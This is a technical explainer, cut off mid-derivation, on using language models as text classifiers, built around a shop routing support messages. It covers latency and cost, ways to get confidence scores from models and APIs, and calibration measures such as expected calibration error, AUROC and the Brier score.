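# Latency and Calibration of Language Models Used as Classifiers: How to Measure Them and Why Chat Models Are Poorly Calibrated

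## Language models as classifiers

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Classifiers filter spam, route support messages to the right queue, flag comments that break a site's rules, and choose which of several AI models should handle a request. Engineers used to train a separate classifier for each job. Many of these used only word counts, so they could not distinguish "the dog bites the man" from "the man bites the dog" (Raschka, *Language Models for Text Classification*, 2026). A large language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict text, can do the same jobs given only a written instruction. *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) reports that much of the AI in business software now does this kind of work, often by generating text that other code must convert back into a label.

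Software that acts on a classifier's labels needs them to be accurate and to arrive quickly and cheaply enough for the job. It also needs the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence in a label matches how often labels with that confidence are right. Chat models tend to be poorly calibrated, largely because of how developers train them.

Suppose an online furniture shop receives 1,000 support messages, and a model sorts each one into one of four queues (delivery, billing, returns or other). The model gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. Staff have also sorted all 1,000 messages by hand, so the shop can check every label. One message reads, "The second parcel never came, but you billed me for both." Delivery seems like the best queue, though billing is also plausible.

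### Tokens, probabilities and the two phases of a request

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings (a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

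p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary contains only the shop's four labels, and the message about the parcel produces scores of 3 for "delivery", 2 for "billing", 0 for "returns" and −1 for "other". Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change the probabilities. A token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable.

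To produce text, the software running the model picks a token from this distribution, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. If it returns only the word "delivery", the output omits both the 0.70 for delivery and the 0.26 for billing. The 0.70 is the probability that "delivery" is the next token, and softmax does not guarantee that 70% of such messages belong in the delivery queue.

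A language model handles each request in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for later steps to reuse. During decode, it generates output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of energy use, describes prefill as limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic, whereas during decode the processor spends most of its time loading the model's weights and stored results from memory.

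The reading phase ends by producing the probability distribution for the first new token, as *Collaborative Large Language Model Inference via Resource-Aware Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains. If a single token is enough to identify the label, the answer and its probability are available before the model generates anything. Each additional token, whether in an explanation or in punctuation and field names around the label, adds one sequential step.

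### How developers train a model

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to give as much probability as possible to the token that comes next in existing text. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to example answers to instructions. Preference training optimises for the answers people prefer. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) does this with reinforcement learning against a second model that predicts human ratings, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model generates solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics or programming, and training makes the solutions that pass an automatic check more probable.

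All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually produces a chat model. Developers vary the order and mix of its stages. Pretraining and instruction tuning both score the probability that the model assigns to a particular text. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead score the answers the model produces, usually with no term for the model's confidence.

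### Four ways to get a label

The encoder classifier is the oldest of the current methods. An encoder such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a whole text into a list of numbers in one pass, without generating text. Engineers add an output layer that computes one score per label from those numbers, then train the whole network on labelled examples. Applying softmax over the four queues, rather than over a vocabulary, gives a probability for each queue directly. The drawbacks are that the method needs labelled data and that adding a fifth queue requires retraining.

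*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three trained encoders, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with two prompted chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the four test sets, AG News is the closest to the furniture shop's problem, since it consists of news articles sorted into four topics. The encoders labelled 94.1% to 94.6% of these articles correctly, and the chat models 88.0% to 91.4%. However, neither chat model is current, and the encoders learned from 120,000 labelled articles. Few furniture shops have that many labelled examples. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best chat model beat the best encoder by nearly two points.

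A prompted chat model needs no training on the task. In Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for developers, the prompt lists the permitted labels, shows several worked examples and tells the model to write its reasoning and then the label. A few lines of code extract the label from the reply. Anthropic recommends the method where labelled data are scarce or the categories keep changing, and says it needs a few dozen labelled examples. The reply contains an explanation and a label but no numerical score. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, complains that the outputs are often hard labels and that, where an interface does expose token probabilities, there is no particular reason to believe them. Chat models also sometimes depart from the required format or refuse to answer, and developers have to write code to handle those cases.

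A company with one large, stable task can instead train a small generative model to do only that task. One method is distillation, in which the small model learns from the output of a larger one. Witteveen recounts how LinkedIn did this for its recommendation systems. Its engineers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on a detailed product policy. They then distilled it into a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and distilled that into one with 0.6 billion, which now handles live traffic. A small generative classifier still produces its label as tokens, but each token takes far less computation than it would with a large model. Like an encoder, it is limited to the task it was trained on.

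A decision model is a recent kind of general model that its provider serves only for choices, scores and yes/no answers, each with probabilities. It generates no text. TypeSafe AI, a start-up, launched Jev, the product that popularised the idea, in September 2026. A developer sends the text with one or more questions, and *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists the three permitted kinds: whether a statement is true, which of several options fits, and where the text falls on a scale. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) uses the example of a message from a customer who has paid twice and wants a refund. This message needs one question of each kind: which team should handle it, how urgent it is, and whether the customer is asking for money back.

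A decision model takes the labels with the request, as a chat model does, and returns a probability for every label, as an encoder does. *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation of Snowflake, a data company that offers its own decision model, gives an example in which the model classifies a document as an invoice, a contract or a receipt. The model gives "invoice" a probability of 0.996, "receipt" 0.002 and "contract" 0.001. It also returns a separate "confidence" value of 0.976, which reflects the spread of probability over all three options. Snowflake warns that the two measures are not interchangeable, so a rule set for one can give wrong results if it is applied to the other.

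TypeSafe has disclosed little about how Jev works. SemIf, an open imitation, shows that the task does not require a new kind of network. It uses an ordinary generative model, Qwen3.5-4B, with unchanged weights and reads the probabilities of the options directly. Witteveen reports that SemIf's developers measured about one second for 21 questions, against more than five seconds when the same model wrote out its answers. The two methods agreed on 18 of the 21 questions. The test is small, and agreement does not show that either method is accurate, but the three disagreements suggest that reading a probability and generating an answer are not quite the same measurement.

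In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev cannot hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that it can only give answers from the list. But Vitale (2026), who designed a programming interface for decision models, warns in *Typed Probabilistic Decisions in Java with Decision Models and Spring AI* that they can still be wrong. Jev also doesn't give reasons for its answers. Willison points out that if it marks a message as spam, the developer gets a number but isn't told which words produced it. Raschka doubts that Jev would be better, faster or cheaper than a classifier built for a narrow, well-defined task, but Jev is appealing because developers don't have to build a classifier themselves.

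### What the probability is for

A probability for each label lets the furniture shop treat doubtful messages differently instead of acting on all 1,000 labels alike. Suppose a person can check a label for $1 and always gets it right, and a message in the wrong queue costs the shop $5 in delay and annoyance. If a label is right with probability p, acting on it unchecked costs 5 × (1 − p) dollars on average, which is less than the $1 check when p is above the threshold of 0.8. The message about the parcel, at 0.70, would cost $1.50 on average if left unchecked, so it should go to a person. A message at 0.90 would cost 50 cents on average, so it doesn't need a check.

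The rule works only if the stated confidence matches how often the labels are right. Suppose that labels with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right only 70% of the time. Each of them then costs the shop $1.50 on average, which is more than a check would cost. The software still accepts them all without a check, and nothing in the output shows that the confidence is too high.

Users with labelled examples can partly compensate for poor calibration by testing different thresholds. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that looks for failures in the logs of an AI system and scores every failure 0.40 and every sound log 0.10. The usual threshold of 0.50 would catch no failures, while a threshold of 0.30 would catch all of them without a false alarm. The failures' scores are far too low as probabilities, but they are all higher than the sound logs'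 scores, so moving the threshold is enough. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap, and any threshold trades precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) against recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). Saha gives cancer screening as a case that favours recall and criminal trials as one that favours precision. If the model returns only a hard label, the user cannot adjust this trade-off.

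The shop could also send doubtful messages to a larger, more expensive model instead of a person. The same calculation applies, with the price of that model's answer replacing the $1 and some allowance for its errors. Engineers call this a cascade. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of calibrated confidence as letting the surrounding system decide when to trust a model and when to fall back on something else. An overconfident cheap model can weaken a cascade without anyone noticing, because the messages it gets wrong never reach the better model.

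### Why delay and price matter at volume

Almost any method is affordable for 1,000 messages. Valdes Gonzalez found that an AG News request to GPT-4o without worked examples took about 106 input tokens and one output token, and that a million such requests cost $276 at January 2026 prices. DistilBERT cost $5.73 per million, assuming a server that stays busy. For 1,000 messages of that length, the furniture shop would pay 28 cents with GPT-4o or just over half a cent with DistilBERT, a difference too small to base the choice on. A platform with a million such messages a day would pay about $100,000 a year with GPT-4o or about $2,100 with DistilBERT.

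Long outputs can raise these costs severalfold. GPT-4o's output tokens cost $10 per million, compared with $2.50 for input tokens. If the model wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before each label, as Anthropic's ticket prompt might well lead it to do, that would add $1,000 to the $276. Worked examples in the prompt also add to the cost. On AG News, they more than tripled GPT-4o's input, to 357 tokens, but raised accuracy by less than two points.

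Latency matters when a person or another program is waiting for the result. A typical AG News request took 411 milliseconds with GPT-4o and 1,435 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, again without worked examples, and between 108 and 197 with the encoders. A shop that sorts its messages overnight can ignore the difference, especially since it can send many requests at once. But at those speeds, an AI agent that calls a classifier before each of 20 successive steps would spend about 29 seconds waiting for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about two for DistilBERT.

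Valdes Gonzalez puts the encoders' advantage at one to two orders of magnitude in both cost and delay. The cost figures support this, but the delay figures mostly do not. On AG News, the encoders were roughly 2 to 13 times faster. On the film reviews, which are much longer, RoBERTa running on two processor cores was slower than GPT-4o, with a typical delay of 622 milliseconds against 345. A classifier's speed depends on the length of the text and the machine it runs on, as well as on which of the four kinds it is.

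## Where the confidence number comes from

The furniture shop sends any label with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, so it needs a confidence for every label. Developers can get this number in four ways. The label probability comes from the model's next-token distribution. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Verbalised confidence is a number the model writes when asked, such as "85%". Agreement is the share of repeated runs that produce the same label. The four numbers for one message can fall on different sides of 0.8, and many current chat models do not provide all of them.

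### Label probability

The parcel example assumed a vocabulary of only the shop's four labels. A real vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and some of the probability goes to tokens that belong to no label. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, remove that share by rescaling. They first compute a raw confidence c for each label y, given the input x, by multiplying the probabilities of the label's tokens:

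c(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Here T is the number of tokens in the label. They then divide by the total for all the permitted labels:

ĉ(y | x) = c(y | x) / Σ_y' c(y' | x)

Rescaling can change which of two messages looks more doubtful. Suppose that for one message the model gives "delivery" 0.60, the other three labels 0.02 in total, and unrelated tokens 0.38. For another message it gives "delivery" 0.65, "billing" 0.33 and unrelated tokens 0.02. Before rescaling, the first message looks more doubtful. After rescaling, "delivery" has a probability of 0.97 for the first message and only 0.66 for the second, which makes sense because only the second has a serious rival label.

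Xie and colleagues compared raw and rescaled confidence on five open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) and seven tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidence values would score about 0.5. On the AG News articles, rescaling raised AUROC from 0.43 to 0.72 for Google's small Gemma 3 4B, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 for GLM-4 9B. Xie and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but five of their 35 comparisons got slightly worse, with the largest drop from 0.80 to 0.78. Rescaling probably matters most for models that put a lot of probability on tokens outside the list.

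Rescaling also hides how much probability the labels had in total. If a model is about to refuse and gives all four labels a total of 0.03, with 0.02 on "delivery", the rescaled value for "delivery" is 0.67, which looks like an ordinary confidence score. A developer can catch this by recording the total before dividing by it.

Interfaces that expose token probabilities usually return them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and less probable tokens have more negative values. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide, gives an example in which a model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as neutral, positive or negative. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the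 first to 0.988.

Dong suggests accepting a label only if its probability is above a threshold, such as 90%, or flagging it when the top two logprobs are close. The gap between two tokens' logprobs equals the gap between the model's original scores for those tokens. For the parcel message, "delivery" scored 3 and "billing" scored 2, so the gap is 1.

### Reading the right tokens

The formula looks simple, but a developer can easily apply it to the wrong tokens. One reason is that the same word can occupy several places in the vocabulary, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Suppose the shop asks whether a message requests a refund, and the model gives "Yes" 0.62, " yes" 0.08, "No" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.10. Both spellings of "yes" mean the same thing, so the developer should add them before rescaling:

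(0.62 + 0.08) / (0.62 + 0.08 + 0.20) = 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78

Code that looks only for "Yes" and "No" would get a confidence of 0.76, and code that takes the raw probability of "Yes" would get 0.62. The error grows when one label has many common spellings and the other has few.

Labels of several tokens are harder to score. If the shop had queues called "order status" and "order change", both might start with the token "order", and the probabilities at the first position could not distinguish them. Suppose "order" has probability 0.60, and after it "status" has 0.70 and "change" 0.30. Multiplying gives the two labels probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18. But if an interface returns alternatives only at each position of the text it generated, it does not return the probabilities of the later tokens in a label that starts with a different word. With an open-weight model, the developer can append each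 label to the message and have the model score it, reusing the stored results from prefill. An easier solution is to give each queue a letter, since a single letter is normally one token. The multiple-choice tests that Xie and colleagues used have options lettered this way.

Many interfaces also return only the most probable tokens at each position, often at most 20. Xie and colleagues assign a probability of zero to any token outside the top 20. This does little harm for a yes/no question, because at least 20 tokens are at least as probable as the missing one, so its probability cannot exceed 1/21, or about 0.048, and is usually far smaller. It would be a bigger problem for a shop with 50 queues, because at least 30 of them would always be assigned a probability of zero, including some that are occasionally correct.

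Chat models may also start with a pleasantry. If the reply begins "Sure, this looks like a delivery problem", most of the probability at the first position goes to opening phrases and almost none to the labels. Xie and colleagues therefore ask for only "Yes" or "No" in their prompt and stop the model after one token. Developers used to be able to write the start of the reply themselves, so that the label had to come next. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026 for high-volume work, can return an error for requests that do this.

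Another option is a schema, a format that the provider's software forces the output to follow, as in Dong's restaurant example. However, in January 2026, a user who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification reported in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list whenever a schema was on.

### P(True)

P(True) turns any answer into a yes/no classification. The model first answers the question. The developer then sends the question and answer back, asks whether the answer is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the total probability of "yes" and "no", as in the refund example. Xie and colleagues use P(True) for arithmetic problems and trivia questions, where a right answer can take many forms. Without it, the probability of a right answer would be split among forms such as "Sinclair Lewis", "Lewis" and "It was Sinclair Lewis".

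A classifier with fixed labels has less need of it, but the shop could still ask, "Is delivery the right queue for this message?" The probability of "yes" need not match the label probability. The model might give "delivery" 0.70 and then give "yes" 0.85, in which case whether a person sees the message depends on which number the shop uses. If the shop asked the same question about billing, the answer might be 0.40. Each question is a separate yes/no choice, so the values for the four queues need not add up to one.

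P(True) can rank answers well and still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for P(True) on trivia questions that the unmodified Qwen3 4B Instruct answered from memory. They also tested a system that looks up documents whenever P(True) is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25.0% to 30.6%. Fewer than 6% of the questions had a P(True) between those two values, so the developers had little room to adjust how cautious the system was. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning.

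### Verbalised confidence

Asking a model to write out its confidence works with any chat model, because it needs only text. The model generates the number "0.85" like any other text. That number doesn't have to be calculated from the 0.70 probability the model computed for "delivery" a moment earlier, so the two can differ.

The best-known evidence for this method comes from an earlier generation of models. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on short factual questions. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. In one version, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. In another, they asked for several guesses, each with a probability, and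 kept the one the model rated most probable. They used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

They compared these stated numbers with what they call the label probability. Most of the commercial interfaces did not return token probabilities, so they estimated it by running each question ten times and taking the share of runs that gave the most common answer. What stated confidence beat in this study was therefore agreement among ten samples. The figures for GPT-4 are expected calibration errors, which measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

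| GPT-4's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped a great deal on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. Even so, GPT-4's stated confidence on TruthfulQA was off by about 20 points on average.

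Small changes to the prompt also affected the error. GPT-3.5's error on SciQ was 0.234 when it gave one guess and its probability in the same reply, and 0.340 when the researchers asked for the probability in a second message. They also let the models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. With this method, GPT-4's error on SciQ was 0.148. Replacing the survey's numbers with the model's actual accuracy for each phrase, measured on other questions, reduced the error to 0.028. Because this correction was fitted to labelled examples, the improvement reflects the value of labelled data more than the model's choice of words.

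Llama-2, the only open-weight model in the study, gave mixed results. On TriviaQA, stating a confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071. But its Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, worsened from 0.156 to 0.186, even after the researchers rescaled both signals. The stated numbers were closer to the model's average accuracy but were worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

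The study also scored only the confidence in the chosen answer. Label probabilities give a value for every option, so a shop could see that "billing" is the likely alternative for the parcel message. A single stated percentage gives no information about the alternatives, so a test that scored all the options could favour token probabilities, even though this study favoured stated confidence. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence for preferring stated confidence to label probabilities when the list of queues is fixed and a developer can read the probabilities directly.

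### Agreement among repeated samples

To measure agreement, the developer runs the same message several times with random sampling and counts the labels. If the model gives "delivery" seven times out of ten, the confidence is 0.7. When the model answers with a single token and the software samples from its unaltered distribution, this share is just a noisy estimate of the probability that the model had already computed. With n runs and a true probability p, the standard error is

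√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7 and ten runs, the standard error is 0.145. A message with p = 0.7 would meet the shop's threshold of 0.8 about 38% of the time, by getting eight or more matching labels out of ten. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 525 runs.

Tian and colleagues found that doubling the runs to 20 did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration, so noise is not the only weakness. If the model's distribution is too confident, more samples only give a more precise estimate of that distribution.

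The sampling settings can make the problem worse. Many services have a setting called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.7, a one-token label with a probability of 0.75 is the only token kept, so every sample returns it and the agreement is 100%. Tian and colleagues left the Claude models at their default top-p of 0.7, which probably inflated the agreement they measured.

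Repeated sampling is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning before the label, because the label's token probability then depends on that reasoning. If the model has just written "so this belongs in delivery", it will assign "delivery" a probability close to 1, however ambiguous the message was. Ten runs can produce different lines of reasoning, and the share that end in "delivery" reflects that variation.

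### What each signal adds to the bill

The label probability adds no cost if the model would produce the label anyway and the labels differ in their first token. Each of the other methods needs extra requests or extra output. The table uses the earlier example of GPT-4o sorting news articles, with about 106 input tokens and one output token per article. It assumes 20 tokens for any added instruction, five for a written confidence, and no discount for sending the same article twice.

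| Signal | Extra requests | Extra output tokens | Extra delay | Cost per million articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0 | 0 | none | $276 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0 | about 5 | about 5 decode steps | about $375 |
| P(True) | 1 | 1 | a second request | about $600 |
| Agreement, ten runs | 9 | 9 | small if run in parallel | about $2,760 |

For P(True), the second request cannot start until the first has finished, so the typical delay of 411 milliseconds would roughly double. The ten runs can be sent at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest run. Reusing the stored prefill results for the article would reduce the computation for both methods. The label probability also requires extra computation if the labels have several tokens and the developer wants an exact probability for each label.

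### Which interfaces return logprobs

The label probability and P(True) both require token probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can access. Xie and colleagues used vLLM, a program for running such models, and set it to return one output token along with the 20 most probable candidates. Decision models return probabilities as their normal output. The large providers of chat models have become more restrictive, though how clearly they document this varies.

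*Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers moving to GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, tells them to remove logprobs from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so neither can return logprobs. Developers who want label probabilities from OpenAI have to use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with the reasoning effort set to "none". The guide does not cover GPT-6.2.

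Users had already found this restriction in earlier models. In March 2026 one of them quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Switching reasoning off did not always solve the problem. A user who tested four models found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed when asked for two or more. Rescaling over four queues requires the probabilities of more than one token. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 candidates, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

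Google introduced logprobs for Gemini and later withdrew them from newer models. Dong announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in July 2025, with up to 20 candidates per position. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, were failing with an error that the model did not support logprobs. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. An undated reply on Google's forum described the change as "WAI" ("working as intended") and said that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

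The forum reply is the most direct statement about the Gemini 3 models, and it does not mention Gemini 4. Google Cloud's reference documentation still lists the two logprob settings, but that does not guarantee that a particular model accepts them. LossFunctionary pointed out in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API, another way to call its models, does not have the settings. A reply explained that Google had designed this API to return only the single best answer.

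Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers call Claude with code written for OpenAI's interface. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as "ignored" and says that most unsupported settings produce no error. A classifier switched from an OpenAI model to Claude this way could therefore still return labels, but without confidence values. The layer also allows only one answer per request, so ten samples require ten requests.

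If a model does not return logprobs, the shop can ask it to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and count how often each answer comes up. It could also estimate P(True) by asking the yes/no question several times, as Tian and colleagues did. These methods get expensive with models that reason before every answer. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 always does so, and its output costs $40 per million tokens. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per message, labelling the shop's 1,000 messages once would cost about $8 in output, and labelling them ten times to measure agreement would cost about $80. The shop would pay a person the same amount to check 80 of the messages.

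## What calibration is and how to measure it

The shop can't judge a confidence of 0.8 from a single message, because the label is simply right or wrong. It has to collect many labels with that confidence and count how many were right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat calibration as a property of many predictions taken together. If ŷ is the label the model chose, Y the right label and C the confidence, a calibrated model satisfies

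P(Y = ŷ | C = p) = p for every value of p

### One label or all of them

This formula covers only the chosen label. A stricter definition covers every probability the model returns. If the model gives K labels the probabilities q = (q_1, …, q_K), it is calibrated for all labels when

P(Y = k | q) = q_k for every label k and every q

Suppose 100 messages get the same probabilities as the one about the parcel: 0.70 for delivery, 0.26 for billing, 0.03 for returns and 0.01 for other. Of these messages, 70 belong in delivery and ten in each of the other queues. The model meets the first definition because its confidence in "delivery" matches the share of messages that belong there. It fails the second because "billing" is correct for 10% of the messages instead of 26%, and "other" for 10% instead of 1%. These errors do no harm if the shop uses only the chosen label, but they would mislead staff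 who look at the second most probable queue.

The definitions can differ even for a yes/no question. Suppose a model answers "refund" 100 times and "no refund" 100 times, always with confidence 0.90. If 80 of the "refund" answers and all the "no refund" answers are right, the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. These errors cancel out when the groups are combined, because 90% of all the answers are right. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) describes checking only the chosen label as perhaps the biggest weakness of the usual calibration measure.

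### Accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is separate from both accuracy and discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with an image classifier that is right half the time. The table shows four ways of assigning confidence to its labels. Each splits the images into two halves, though not always the same halves.

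| Confidence in each half | Share right in each half | Calibrated? | Share right if the user keeps only the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | yes | 60% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | yes | 50%, since the user has to pick at random |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | no | 80% |

Accuracy is 50% in every row. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. The overconfident scores of 0.9 and 0.7 separate correct answers from errors just as well as the calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

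The overconfident scores cannot predict accuracy. They average 0.80, so a user who trusted them and wanted 80% of the labels to be right would keep every image, but only 50% of the labels would be right. The average of calibrated scores is a fair estimate of accuracy, even on new images that nobody has labelled.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose the shop's model gives only three different confidence values to its 1,000 messages. Comparing its labels with those of the staff gives these results:

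| Confidence | Messages | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model is right on 800 messages, an accuracy of 0.80, while its average confidence is 0.87.

A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that are right against the model's confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits it to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. All three of the shop's points are below the diagonal, including the one where confidence is 0.95 and the share right is 0.90.

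Real models usually give many different confidence values, so the diagram groups them into ranges called bins, with one bar for each. The bins can have equal widths, such as 0.8 to 0.9, or hold equal numbers of predictions. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) used bins of equal width to examine Jev, TypeSafe's decision model. On HateXplain, a set of posts labelled by people for hateful and offensive speech, Jev gave 45.5% of its labels a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 67.4% of those labels were right.

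Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each bin b, let n_b be the number of predictions, acc_b the share that are right and conf_b their average confidence. With N predictions in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

For the shop's model,

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07

On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by seven percentage points. Here the ECE equals the difference between the average confidence and the overall accuracy, 0.87 − 0.80, because the model is overconfident in all three groups. If it were underconfident in one group, the gaps would partly cancel in that difference but not in the ECE.

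Now suppose the shop keeps the same labels but replaces every confidence value with 0.80. All 1,000 messages fall in one bin, where 80% of the labels are right, so the ECE drops to 0. But the shop can no longer use confidence to choose which messages a person should check, whereas the original values showed that the 100 messages at 0.60 were the riskiest.

A model can even be calibrated for all labels while ignoring the message. If 45% of the shop's messages belong in delivery, the model can always give delivery 0.45 and each other queue its usual share. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities, describes constant prediction as the easiest way to calibrate any classifier. Constant prediction also removes all discrimination, because every message gets the same probabilities.

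### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. If C_right and C_wrong are the confidence values of a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, then

AUROC = P(C_right > C_wrong) + ½ × P(C_right = C_wrong)

The shop has 800 right labels and 200 wrong ones, which make 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 86,100 pairs, and the two are tied in 53,800. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (86,100 + 26,900) / 160,000, or about 0.71. For the constant model every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

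Changing the shop's three confidence values to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 would remove all the miscalibration but leave the AUROC at 0.71, because the messages would stay in the same order. Changing them to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would also leave the AUROC at 0.71, but it would be far worse for a shop that uses a threshold of 0.8, because all three values are above it.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. If c_i is the confidence and y_i the outcome, counted as 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, then

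Brier score = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A correct label at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The shop's model totals 147.5, which gives a score of 0.1475. The constant model scores 0.16. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks the two models in the opposite order from ECE.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To see why, suppose a label is right with probability a and the model reports c. The expected score is

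a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = a. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. The absolute difference |c − y| would reward overconfidence, because a model whose labels are right 70% of the time could lower its average score from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 1 instead of 0.70.

Averaging the expected score over groups that share the same confidence splits the Brier score into three parts. If a_b is the share right in group b, c_b its confidence and ā the overall accuracy, then

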